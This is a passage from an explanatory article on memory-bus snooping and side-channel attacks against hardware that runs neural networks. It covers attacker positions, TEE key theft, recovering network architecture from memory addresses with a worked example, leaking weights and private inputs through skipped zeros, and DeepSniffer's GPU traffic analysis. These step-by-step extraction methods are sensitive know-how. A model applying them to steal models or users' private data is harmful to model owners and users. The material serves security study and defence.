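# Bus snooping and memory-bus monitoring of shared hardware that runs machine learning

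## What passes over the memory buses of a machine running a neural network, and who could watch it?

Bus snooping means recording the signals on a computer's internal wiring with a device attached to it. A processor keeps only a little data on its own chip, and the rest sits in separate memory chips. A memory bus, which is a set of wires and the signalling rules for using them, carries commands, addresses and data between the two. Running a large neural network creates heavy traffic on the bus because the network does not fit on the chip and the processor has to fetch it repeatedly. Someone who records this traffic, or who only notices how it slows down their own program on the same machine, may learn about the network or the people using it. Designers of processor caches also use "bus snooping" for an unrelated technique, in which caches monitor a shared bus to keep their copies of data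 consistent, but here the term always means eavesdropping.

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic steps grouped into layers. Each layer combines the block of numbers it receives with weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and passes the results to the next layer. These results, called activations, change with every input. The network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. Running a trained network on a new input is called inference. Most of the arithmetic happens on an accelerator, a processor built for it, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or the smaller neural processing unit (NPU) found in phones and cameras.

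### The path of one request

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server sold for machine learning, contains eight GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total. It also has two Intel CPUs and 32 removable memory modules, which together provide 2 TB of host memory. PCIe connects the CPUs to the GPUs and other devices, and a separate link, NVLink, connects the GPUs to one another.

Before any request arrives, the host copies the model's weights across PCIe into GPU memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives their size as 140 GB for Llama-3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory cannot hold them all, so the model has to be split across several.

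When a user sends the model a question, software on the host turns the text into tokens, which are word fragments represented by numbers, and places them in host memory. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes how work then reaches an NVIDIA GPU. The host software writes a group of commands into a buffer and updates a register on the GPU to signal that they are ready. The GPU fetches the commands, and its copy engine moves the input from host memory into GPU memory. Further commands each launch a kernel, a program that runs across many of the GPU's cores. A launch command includes the address of the program's code, its parameters and the arrangement of its threads. One layer may need several kernels. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran timing tests on a stripped-down imitation of a 36-layer language model,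 in which each step of text generation took about 181 launches.

From this point on, most of the traffic runs between the GPU and its own memory. For each layer, the GPU reads the weights and input activations, and it writes the output activations back to memory unless they fit in its on-chip caches.

Language models add another kind of data, the key-value cache, or KV cache. They produce text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the GPU stores intermediate results for every earlier token in this cache instead of recomputing them. (These "keys" have nothing to do with encryption.) *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic usually limits the speed. During decode, it generates the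 answer token by token, and memory speed is the limit. Both phases use the KV cache, which grows with the combined length of the prompt and the answer.

The GPU rereads the cache at every decode step, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with long texts the cache can be as large as the weights or larger. The text length at which this happens depends on the model. Singh puts the cache for a single sequence of 128,000 tokens at 42 GB for Llama-3-70B. For DeepSeek R1, which has 670 GB of weights, *BOOST* (2026) gives about 1 GB per user at 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek R1 is also a "mixture of experts" model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights. The model uses only a few of these blocks for any one token, so the weights the GPU fetches depend partly on what the user wrote.

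All users of a model share one set of weights, while each request has its own KV cache. Serving software commonly divides the cache into fixed-size blocks and, as *FlashAccel* (2026) describes, keeps them after the request finishes in case a later request can reuse them. A user's data can therefore stay in memory after the user has read the answer.

After a GPU chooses a token, the token goes back over PCIe to host memory, where software turns it into text. The token is a number a few bytes long, but the GPUs may have read well over a hundred gigabytes from their own memory to produce it.

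This division of traffic can change. When GPU memory runs short, software can move part of the KV cache to host memory, and reading it back then adds traffic to PCIe or NVLink. NVIDIA designed its 2026 Vera Rubin platform partly for this use. A direct link between processor and GPU carries 1.8 TB per second, about seven times as much as the GPU's PCIe interface, and programs can treat the two memories as one pool.

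### Exposed wires and sealed packages

Host memory in most servers comes on modules, with DDR5 as the current standard. The modules plug into slots, as PCIe cards do, and copper traces on the circuit board connect the memory slots to the processor. An attacker can place an interposer, a small circuit board that copies or alters the signals, between a module and its slot. Many GPUs outside data centres use GDDR memory, in separate chips on the board next to the GPU. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) considers devices with GDDR memory that leave their owner's premises, and assumes that an attacker can tap the GDDR bus. The attacker gets the whole model if the data on the bus is unencrypted.

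Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. Manufacturers stack the memory dies and put the stacks in the same package as the GPU chip, with a slice of silicon, called a silicon interposer, carrying the wires between them. This interposer is a permanent part of the product and is unrelated to the attacker's circuit board. Its wiring is much denser than a circuit board's. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack of HBM3E has 1,024 pins and delivers 1,254 GB per second, while one DDR5 module delivers about 51 GB per second. HBM4, new in 2026, has 2,048 pins per stack.

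Volos and colleagues regard copper traces as easy to snoop on and tamper with, but they consider it extremely hard to open a GPU package and tap the silicon wiring, even for someone in possession of the GPU. They consider it reasonable to trust memory inside the package, and much later work on GPU security makes the same assumption. They mention, but set aside, the possibility that someone involved in assembling the package could insert a malicious die between the GPU and its memory.

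In a data-centre GPU, the heaviest traffic (weights, activations and most of the KV cache) travels over connections that are very difficult to probe. Inputs, outputs and the initial copy of the weights cross exposed links. In a camera or car computer with memory chips on the board, nearly all traffic crosses exposed links. Vera Rubin falls somewhere between the two because its host memory, up to 1.5 TB per processor, is on removable modules and holds any KV cache that software moves out of the GPU.

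### What an observer can record

One part of a memory bus carries data, and another carries commands and addresses. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, explain what an eavesdropper can learn from the commands and addresses. Memory chips store data in banks, each divided into rows and columns. A bank can have only one row open at a time, in a row buffer. To read data, the processor sends an "activate" command with a row number, then a "read" command with a column number. A "precharge" command closes the row before another one opens. By tracking which row is open in each bank, an observer can work out the location of every read and write, to within a 64-byte block on the machine Lee and colleagues used. Listing these locations with their times gives a trace, a time-ordered record of what the observer saw.

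Encrypting the data leaves some of this visible. In the Intel system that Lee and colleagues studied, the processor encrypted the contents of protected memory but sent the addresses in the clear, because standard memory modules cannot decrypt an address. An observer could still see the access pattern, which is the set of addresses the processor read and wrote, in what order, how often and when. *NeuroPlug* (2024), which proposes a protection for NPUs, likewise assumes that the data is encrypted but that an observer can read the addresses and tell reads from writes.

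*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) roughly ranks the signals by what they reveal. Unencrypted data reveals the model itself, and addresses alone are enough to recover the architecture. If a defence hides the addresses as well, the timing of accesses can still reveal how the layers connect.

PCIe traffic is coarser than memory-bus traffic. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, use it to find when kernels start and finish and the size of each copy between host and GPU. They take the address, type and time of each access from the GPU's memory bus. From both records, they calculate how much data each kernel read and wrote, and how many kernels later that data was read back.

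A bus trace is always incomplete, because nothing appears on the bus when the processor finds what it needs in an on-chip cache. Lee and colleagues note that the large caches of modern processors, from 4 to 64 MB, hide most of an ordinary program's memory accesses. They hide less of a large language model's accesses, because its weights are thousands of times bigger than the caches. An observer must also translate the raw locations in the trace, because memory controllers scatter neighbouring addresses across banks according to rules that Intel does not publish.

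Someone can learn about memory traffic without observing the bus. Reading from a memory row that is already open is faster than reading from one that must first be opened, so a program can time its own reads to infer whether another program has recently used the same row. This is a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals something about a computation. When two programs use such a signal on purpose, with one creating delays and the other timing them, it is a covert channel. A covert-channel experiment proves that a signal gets through, but not that an uncooperative victim would leak anything useful.

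### What an attacker may want

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, sort the targets of such attacks into architecture, parameters (mainly weights) and inputs. Knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a similar model and practise on it, for instance by finding small changes to an image that cause a wrong classification, but it is not enough to copy the original. The weights allow a thief to copy the model completely without the cost of training it. Inputs may be medical scans or private messages, and a language model's outputs can be just as sensitive.

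Stealing a cryptographic key requires capturing far less data than stealing a network's weights, because a key is short and has a fixed length, while a network may have billions of weights. The keys most relevant here belong to trusted execution environments.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. A confidential VM is a virtual machine, the simulated computer that cloud customers rent, running entirely inside a TEE. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has extended the scheme to its GPUs, with limits on what it encrypts. Attestation lets a remote customer check that the protection is real. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a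 key traceable to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature before sending anything secret, such as the key that unlocks a model's weights. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge attestations, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) targeted that key in *TEE.fail*.

### Three positions

| Attacker | What they can observe | What the attack assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person with physical access, such as a technician or the owner of a device | Addresses, reads and writes, volumes and timing on exposed wires; also the data, which is readable if unencrypted | Time alone with the machine; recording equipment; useful traffic on the exposed wires; often control of the operating system too |
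| Unprivileged tenant on the same machine | Delays in their own memory accesses; no direct view of anyone else's addresses or data | Work running at the same time as the victim's and sharing a cache, memory or GPU with it; a signal stronger than the noise from other users |
| Operator who controls the host software | Without a TEE, the contents of host and GPU memory; with one, the timing and size of transfers and, in some designs, which 4 KB pages of memory the victim uses | Administrator rights; with a TEE, also some leak that the hardware leaves open |

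Several groups could plausibly get physical access to a machine. Lee and colleagues consider employees of a cloud provider, administrators inside an institution, and customers who attack their own machine because it holds someone else's secrets. KU Leuven (2025), announcing an attack by its researchers, added data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance. For products that contain a model, Hu and colleagues stress that an attacker needs to open only one unit to put every other unit with the same model at risk.

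A tenant can observe the least but gets access most easily, because renting part of a shared machine requires no special rights. Mohammadi and colleagues describe tenants who time accesses to shared caches or measure delays when a GPU switches between customers' work.

Operators see the most on an unprotected machine. Volos and colleagues describe how whoever controls the host software there can read the transfer buffers, change the commands on their way to the GPU and map a customer's GPU memory into a program of their own. A TEE is meant to prevent this, though some traces of activity remain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the driver encrypts the content of its messages to the GPU but not the data describing the message queue.

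Experiments often combine positions. Lee and colleagues attached an interposer and also modified a driver on the host. Chuang and colleagues built equipment that could record only one memory channel. The type of server they used needs at least eight memory modules for its TEE to work, so they changed the operating system to place the victim's data on the channel they were recording. Both attacks would have been much harder for an attacker with a probe and no control of the software.

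TEE makers design against attacks from only some of these positions. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to the work of Chuang and colleagues by placing physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist, and the company plans no fix. Intel (2025) took the same position on its own processors. Researchers who build on these products tend to adopt the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about how someone trained or ran a model, assumes a hostile operator with full control of the host but rules out tampering with the memory bus, so its adversaries include a cloud provider's software but not a technician from the same company with an interposer.

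## How can memory addresses alone reveal a network's structure?

An accelerator that runs a neural network reads and writes memory in an order that follows the network's layers, and encrypting the data does not change that order. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leakage* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) shows how to infer the architecture from the addresses. The attacker in the paper can feed inputs to the accelerator and record the address, type and time of each access to external memory, but cannot read the data.

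They targeted convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. Such a network treats an image as a stack of square grids of numbers, called channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small window of weights, across the stack. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds the products to get one number in the output. Each filter produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 filters turns three channels into 64. The stride is the distance the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros that lets the filter reach past the edge of the input. A pooling layer follows some convolutional layers and shrinks each channel, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 patch.

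### Finding the layers and their sizes

Memory addresses can show where each layer begins on a simple accelerator that finishes one layer before starting the next. Che and Wang's *DNNCloak* describes one that keeps unfinished sums in an on-chip buffer and writes only a layer's finished output to external memory, where the next layer reads it as input. When the accelerator reads from addresses it recently wrote to, an observer can tell that a new layer has begun.

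Che and Wang point out that a jump in weight addresses also marks the start of a new layer, because each layer's weights occupy their own stretch of memory. The same records reveal connections that skip layers, which appear as reads of data that a non-adjacent layer wrote. Hua and colleagues tested SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with such connections.

Within a layer, the observer sorts memory into three regions. The weights are in the region the accelerator only reads, the input is in the region the previous layer wrote, and the output is in the region the current layer writes. Each kind of data normally fills one continuous stretch, so its first and last addresses give its size. The observer has to count distinct addresses rather than total traffic, because an accelerator may read the same input several times.

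These sizes depend on the layer's dimensions. Let the input have width and height W_in and C_in channels, and let the output have width and height W_out and C_out channels. The filters are K numbers wide and K high, the stride is S, the padding on each side is P, and each number takes b bytes. Then:

- input bytes = b·W_in²·C_in
- weight bytes = b·K²·C_in·C_out
- output bytes = b·W_out²·C_out
- W_out = (W_in − K + 2P)/S + 1, with the fraction rounded down

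The observer supplied the image and so knows W_in and C_in for the first layer. That leaves five unknowns (K, C_out, W_out, S and P) and only three equations that contain them. But the unknowns must all be whole numbers, and few combinations of whole numbers satisfy the equations.

### A worked example

Suppose each number takes one byte and the attacker submits a 32×32-pixel image with three channels. The observer sees the accelerator read 3,072 bytes of input, which matches 32×32×3. The accelerator also reads 1,728 bytes that it never writes, and it writes 65,536 bytes.

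The read-only region gives K²·3·C_out = 1,728, so K²·C_out = 576, where K is the filter width and C_out is the number of output channels. The output gives W_out²·C_out = 65,536, where W_out is the output width. Since K² must divide 576, K can only be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24. Each value of K fixes C_out, which fixes W_out.

| K | C_out = 576/K² | W_out² = 65,536/C_out | W_out | Widest possible output |
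|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 113.8 | not whole | 32 |
| 2 | 144 | 455.1 | not whole | 33 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,024 | 32 | 34 |
| 4 | 36 | 1,820.4 | not whole | 35 |
| 6 | 16 | 4,096 | 64 | 37 |
| 8 | 9 | 7,281.8 | not whole | 39 |
| 12 | 4 | 16,384 | 128 | 43 |
| 24 | 1 | 65,536 | 256 | 55 |

Four filter widths give a whole number for the output width, but the last column rules out three of them. The padding P is at most K − 1, because any more would be pointless: the filter would sometimes cover only zeros. The output is therefore at most 31 + K wide, which it reaches with the maximum padding and a stride of 1. For a 6×6 filter that is 37, far short of the required 64, and the 12×12 and 24×24 filters fall even further short. That leaves a 3×3 filter with 64 output channels, a stride of 1 and a padding of 1. The observer now knows that the next layer's input is 32×32×64 and can repeat the calculation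 there.

The example leaves out biases, constants that many networks add to each filter's output. One bias per filter would add 64 bytes to the read-only region here, and the observer would have to include them in the equation.

### When several answers fit

Pooling makes the problem harder because many accelerators pool a layer's output before writing it, so the observer sees only the smaller grid. Suppose the accelerator in the example had written 16,384 bytes, or 16×16×64. A 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 would explain this, but so would a 3×3 filter with a stride of 1 followed by 2×2 pooling. Both have the same input, number of weights and output size.

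Timing can separate them. A convolutional layer uses every weight once at each filter position, so the number of multiplications is:

multiplications = K²·C_in·C_out·W_conv²

Here W_conv is the width of the output before pooling. The stride-2 version needs 1,728 × 16², or about 440,000 multiplications, and the pooled version needs 1,728 × 32², or about 1.77 million. If arithmetic speed limits the accelerator, the pooled version should take about four times as long. If memory speed is the limit, timing helps much less, because both versions move the same amount of data.

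*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) explains that the time per layer is a fairly dependable measurement because neural network accelerators generally follow a schedule fixed in advance, with no conditional branches, and dedicated circuits finish each operation in a set number of cycles. The same regularity means that timing reveals how long a whole layer took but little about any single calculation inside it.

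In their 2018 experiments, Hua and colleagues used timing to narrow the possibilities for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but 24 possible architectures remained. The second convolutional layer, for example, has 5×5 filters, 256 output channels and pooling, which leaves a 13×13 grid. The equations also allow 10×10 filters, 64 output channels and no pooling, which leaves a 26×26 grid. Timing could not rule out the second configuration because both have the same number of weights (614,400) and the same output size (43,264 numbers), and their multiplication counts differ by only about 8%. The first layer also had two possible configurations and the fifth had six, while the choice for the second layer determined the third, giving 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 combinations.

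An attacker can train the candidates and compare their accuracy. The 24 versions of AlexNet classified between 46.5% and 58.8% of test images correctly. The true architecture scored 57.3%, and three of the wrong ones did slightly better, so training did not identify the original. An attacker who only wants a good network may not need the original, however. For SqueezeNet, Hua and colleagues assumed that the repeated modules were identical, which left nine candidates. Three passes through the training data were enough to identify the weak candidates, whereas the original training took about 70.

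Attackers rely heavily on that assumption about identical modules, and on other knowledge of how people design networks. *NeuroPlug* reports that in nearly all the networks it examined, a layer's size was a large square number multiplied by a smaller one. Discarding sizes that do not fit this form shrinks the search considerably. An unusual network would be harder to reconstruct, at least for an attacker who relies on such habits.

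Observers can also use traffic that the basic equations ignore. According to *NeuroPlug*, the number of times the accelerator reads the same input reflects the number of output channels, because each filter reuses that input. The traffic between writing a value and reading it back reflects the size of the layer. Che and Wang measured an average of 95 memory accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and 32 in pooling layers, so the access rate helps distinguish them. Accelerators also divide large layers into tiles, blocks small enough for the on-chip buffer, and loop through them in a fixed order. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023) applied a Fourier transform, which finds repeating cycles in a signal, to the sequence of tiles in the first layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. The result had three peaks, which matched the sizes of the three nested loops.

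### What skipped zeros give away

The equations recover the architecture but not the weights. Hua and colleagues also found a way to learn about the weights when an accelerator reduces memory traffic by not storing zeros.

Zeros are common because many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, after each layer. An accelerator that skips zeros writes less data when more outputs are zero. Someone who watches the writes can then tell when a particular output changes from zero to a nonzero value.

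Suppose the attacker submits an image in which every pixel is zero except one, with value x. An output that this pixel reaches through a weight w is max(0, w·x + b), where b now stands for the filter's bias. If b is positive and w is negative, the output shrinks as the attacker raises x and reaches zero when x = −b/w. If it reaches zero at x = 4, for example, then w = −b/4. The attacker can repeat this for the other weights and express each as a multiple of b, which gives the whole filter except for that common factor. Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker does not set their inputs directly.

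Skipping calculations can also expose a user's data. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, studied networks that choose which low-impact calculations to skip based on the input. The sequence of memory accesses therefore varies with the input, and they used it to infer the network's output. Aysu and Mirbagher Ajorpaz (2026) developed FEATUREBLEED, an attack that uses only response time, not memory addresses. It targets services that add private records to a user's request before running the network. Because the accelerator skips zeros, the total response time depends on those records, and a caller can use it to infer private values. They tested the attack on three datasets, some of them medical.

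Developers prune a network by setting unimportant weights to zero, and many accelerators, called sparse accelerators, store only the nonzero weights and activations. The method in the worked example doesn't work on them because a region's size no longer equals the product of the layer's dimensions. For example, 1,728 bytes of weights, half of them zeros, might take up about 900 bytes when compressed, and no whole-number solution for 900 would describe the real layer.

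HuffDuff, an attack by Dingqing Yang and colleagues that Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduce in simplified form, gets around this by using the edges of the image. The attacker again submits images that are all zeros except for one pixel, moving that pixel between images. When the pixel is in the middle, every position in the filter passes over it. When it is near an edge, part of the filter never reaches it, so fewer outputs become nonzero and the compressed output is smaller.

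In one dimension, take a row of n numbers and a filter of width 2k + 1 that contains no zeros. The number of nonzero outputs for a pixel at position a is:

- a + k, when a is between 1 and k
- n − a + k + 1, when a is between n − k and n
- 2k + 1 everywhere else

As the pixel moves inward from the edge, a filter of width 3 gives counts of 2, 3, 3. Width 5 gives 3, 4, 5, 5, and width 7 gives 4, 5, 6, 7, 7. The count stops rising when it reaches the filter's width, so the attacker can infer the width from the counts.

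Pruned filters contain zeros, which lower the counts. Shrivastava and Sarangi tried filters of widths 3, 5 and 7 with different proportions of zeros on rows of 32 numbers, and each combination still produced a recognisable pattern. They then moved a pixel across 10×10 images and tested a scaled five-layer version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The edge effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened with depth, but some information still leaked from the later layers. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this leak, because it does not change how many outputs are nonzero. The attack requires submitting many specially made images, which an observer who only records other people's requests could not do.

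### Looking inside a dataflow accelerator

In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) aimed to narrow down the 24 candidate structures for AlexNet. They studied dataflow accelerators, which are common in small devices that run networks locally. These chips contain many small processing elements, each with a little memory, and neighbouring elements pass data directly to each other. This reduces reads from a larger buffer by an amount that depends on the filter's shape.

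In one example, four processing elements each compute one number in the same row of the output, using a 2×2 filter with a stride of 1. In the first cycle, the elements need four input numbers. In the second, the filter's next weight needs the inputs one place to the right. Three of these are already in neighbouring elements, so the accelerator reads only one new number. When the filter moves down to its second row, it would need four new inputs again. A filter three numbers wide would have two single reads between the larger ones, so the pattern of reads depends on the filter's width even when two layers move the same total amount of data.

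Weerasena and Mishra applied this to generic models of two accelerator designs. One keeps each weight in place until the chip has finished with it, and the other does the same with each output. They report recovering the full architectures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, a network that locates objects in images. They had to assume typical settings for pooling layers, and they also assumed that the accelerator processes one layer at a time.

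The result is stronger than Hua and colleagues' for AlexNet, but it relies on more detailed information about how the chip reuses data. A probe on an external memory bus would not pick up reads from a buffer inside the chip. Weerasena and Mishra mention hardware Trojans, malicious circuits added during design or manufacture, as one way such devices could leak information. Adding a Trojan is much harder than clipping a device to exposed wires.

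### Recovering layers from bandwidth

An observer may see much less than a list of addresses. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) assumed that the system encrypts both data and addresses, so the attacker learns only how many bytes the accelerator reads in each short interval.

Researchers built an open accelerator design called VTA on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and ran it at 100 MHz. They added a counter for bytes read from memory, which software on the host checked 250,000 times a second, and ran six image classifiers on the accelerator. Each layer loads its weights in tiles, and the accelerator's software chooses the tile size that runs fastest for that layer, so layers of different shapes produce bursts of memory reads that differ in size and spacing.

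The attack uses two programs. The first looks for points where the pattern changes, which should be the boundaries between layers. The second then identifies each layer by comparing its pattern with patterns the attacker recorded earlier from known layers.

| Network | Boundaries | Share of boundaries found | Share of reported boundaries that were real | Layers identified correctly, given perfect boundaries |
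|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 96% | 64–69% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 67% | 66–72% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 96% | 33% | 88% |

The missed boundaries in the three smaller networks were between neighbouring layers with similar traffic. In the deeper ResNets, some layers are so short that the program had trouble locating them. For ResNet-50, two out of three reported boundaries were false. The much better results in the last column assume that the attacker already knows every boundary, so they overstate what the complete attack would achieve on a deep network.

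Across all six networks, the best program identified 95% of layers under that assumption. With only each layer's running time, the figure was 83%, so timing accounted for most of the success. The bandwidth pattern helped mainly with the deeper networks.

Banerjee and colleagues acted as a hostile operator who can read the counter. They argue that an ordinary tenant could do the same by constantly using the memory and noticing when its own bandwidth drops, but they did not test this. Other users and the tenant's own program would add noise to those measurements, so the figures in the table do not apply to that case.

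### Transformers and many users at once

All of these architecture-recovery experiments used convolutional networks. Large language models are transformers, a different design in which most weights belong to large matrices. Companies that run these models usually process many users' requests in one batch.

The basic equations work well on a single transformer layer. Suppose a layer multiplies T tokens by a matrix of weights, turning d_in numbers per token into d_out numbers. If every number takes one byte, the input occupies T·d_in bytes, the weights d_in·d_out bytes and the output T·d_out bytes. Multiplying the input size by the weight size and dividing by the output size gives d_in². With 100,000 bytes of input, 4,000,000 of weights and 400,000 of output, d_in² is 1,000,000, so the layer takes in 1,000 numbers per token and produces 4,000. Batching requests from many users does not hide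 the dimensions of this kind of layer, because it only increases T, which cancels out.

Caches make the structure harder to infer. When a language model generates text, it processes one token per user at each step. If it represents a token with 8,192 two-byte numbers, a batch of 64 users has about 1 MB of activations, which a data-centre GPU can keep on its own chip. The input and output then never reach external memory, so the observer sees only the weights and misses the read-after-write that marks a layer boundary. A block of 4,000,000 one-byte weights could be a 1,000×4,000 matrix or a 2,000×2,000 one. GPUs running convolutional networks also have caches, and *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used machine learning to interpret their memory traffic.

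The KV cache also weakens the boundary rule, because the model rereads earlier entries for each new token. A read of recently written data may therefore mean only that the same layer is working on the next token. In a batch, an observer would also need to tell which blocks of the cache belong to which user.

In the standard transformer design, each attention layer divides its work among several "heads", but the number of heads does not affect the sizes of the weight matrices, so an observer cannot infer it from them. Mixture-of-experts models do not read their weights in a fixed sequence, because the weights they use depend on the text. But most language models repeat one block dozens of times, so an observer who works out that block and counts the repetitions knows most of the architecture.

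The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, which focuses on papers from 2020 to 2025, lists threats to transformers as a direction for future research. It also lists variable input sizes, mixed numerical precision and compiler optimisations as sources of noise in real systems. Mixed precision affects the equations directly, since a model may store each weight in half a byte and each activation in two bytes, and an observer who guesses the wrong format will calculate the wrong dimensions.

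## What has been recovered from the buses of real GPUs?

The equations in the worked example assume that all of each layer's data passes through external memory. A GPU keeps some of that data in its caches and splits each layer into several programs, so an observer can't apply the equations directly. Hu and colleagues instead developed DeepSniffer (posted in 2019, revised version published in 2020), which infers a network's architecture from statistics about its traffic. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues reconstructed entire networks, including the weights, from the traffic between a host and its GPU.

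Zhu and colleagues attached a recording device to a real bus, whereas Hu and colleagues emulated the eavesdropping with NVIDIA's measurement software, without probing a memory bus.

### Why GPU traffic is harder to interpret

The number and type of GPU kernels in a layer vary. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which most frameworks use for neural networks, had seven ways to compute a convolution at the time and chose between them while the program ran. Some use extra kernels to convert the numbers into a form that needs fewer multiplications and then convert the result back. Hu and colleagues found that one convolutional layer could use more than ten kernels and that a typical network used between 65 and 1,500. Counting kernels therefore doesn't reveal how many layers there are or where each one begins and ends.

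The memory traffic is also incomplete and cluttered. Caches serve many of the reads, especially reads of weights, which NVIDIA's libraries are optimized to reuse, so those reads never reach the memory bus. Some of the remaining traffic is temporary working data that is neither a layer's input nor its output. NVIDIA, like Intel, does not publish how it maps addresses to locations on the memory chips.

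Hua and colleagues worked out the sizes first and inferred the layers from them. DeepSniffer instead identifies the type of each layer, then the connections, and estimates the sizes last, so an error in the sizes does not affect the layer types or connections.

### Six measurements for each kernel

DeepSniffer describes each kernel with six numbers:

- its running time, from launch to completion
- the amount of data it reads from GPU memory
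- the amount it writes
- the ratio of data read to data written
- the ratio of its input to its output, with the previous kernel's output standing in for the input
- its dependency distance, which is how many kernels ago the GPU wrote the oldest data that this kernel reads

The 2020 version leaves out the ratio of reads to writes and uses the other five.

These numbers depend on what a layer does. A pooling kernel writes less data than it reads, while a ReLU kernel writes the same amount. A kernel that joins two branches of a network has a large dependency distance, because the first branch's output stays in memory while the GPU computes the second.

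Many kernels still look alike. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to keep them in a steady range, read as much data as they write, as ReLU layers do. Some kernels within a convolution resemble both. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel on its own, they got about 30% wrong on average and more than half wrong in deeper networks.

### Borrowing from speech recognition

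Speech recognition software has a similar problem. It cuts a recording into short frames, and a single frame is often too ambiguous to identify a sound, so the software also uses information about which sounds and words usually follow one another. Hu and colleagues treated each kernel as a frame and the list of layers as the sentence.

This is possible because network designers usually follow a convolution with batch normalisation, ReLU or both, and rarely put a fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) straight after a convolution. Suppose the measurements for one kernel give a 55% chance of ReLU and a 45% chance of batch normalisation. The kernel before it was a convolution and the one after it is almost certainly a ReLU. A second ReLU in a row would change nothing, so batch normalisation is the better guess.

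DeepSniffer learns such patterns with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order and retains information about earlier items. For each kernel, the LSTM estimates the probability of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, and two types that join branches, by adding their outputs or by placing them side by side. A CTC decoder then searches for the most probable list of layers. It merges several kernels into a single layer, just as in speech recognition it merges the many frames of one long vowel into a single letter.

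An attacker needs labelled examples to train this system. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks from common building blocks, varying the connections and layer sizes, and ran them on the GPU to collect measurements. They used 80% of the networks for training and 20% for validation. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network beforehand, but does need a similar GPU and software. The random networks follow common design conventions, so a network with an unusual design might be harder to identify.

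Hu and colleagues scored each prediction by counting the layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, then dividing by the true number of layers. A VGG-16 network with batch normalisation has 49 layers by their count, so an error rate of 0.020 means about one mistake.

| Network | Error rate, 2019 version | Error rate, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | not listed | 0.020 |
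| VGG-16 | 0.020 | not listed |
| VGG-19 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 | not listed |
| NASNet-large | 0.132 | 0.144 |

NASNet-large, a network with many branches that was designed by automated search, needed about one correction for every seven or eight layers. In the detailed example Hu and colleagues give, a ResNet-34, the software identified the convolutions and joins correctly but sometimes missed a batch normalisation or ReLU layer or added one that wasn't there. These mistakes matter little because neither type of layer changes the size of the data.

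Classifying kernels in context greatly reduced errors. As the networks became more complex, the error rate of a classifier that processed one kernel at a time rose from 0.18 to 0.5, while DeepSniffer's rose only from 0.065 to 0.104.

Hu and colleagues also tested inaccurate measurements by adding random errors to the read and write volumes in the validation set. Errors of 5% left the average rate at 0.08, and errors of 30% raised it to 0.16, so the system tolerates wrong volumes fairly well. The test did not include missing kernels or misplaced boundaries between kernels, both of which could easily occur in a real recording.

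### Connections and sizes

The list of layers does not show how they connect. DeepSniffer finds the connections as an observer would on a simpler accelerator, by noticing when a layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote to. If no other layer appears to read a layer's output, DeepSniffer connects that layer to the next one in the list.

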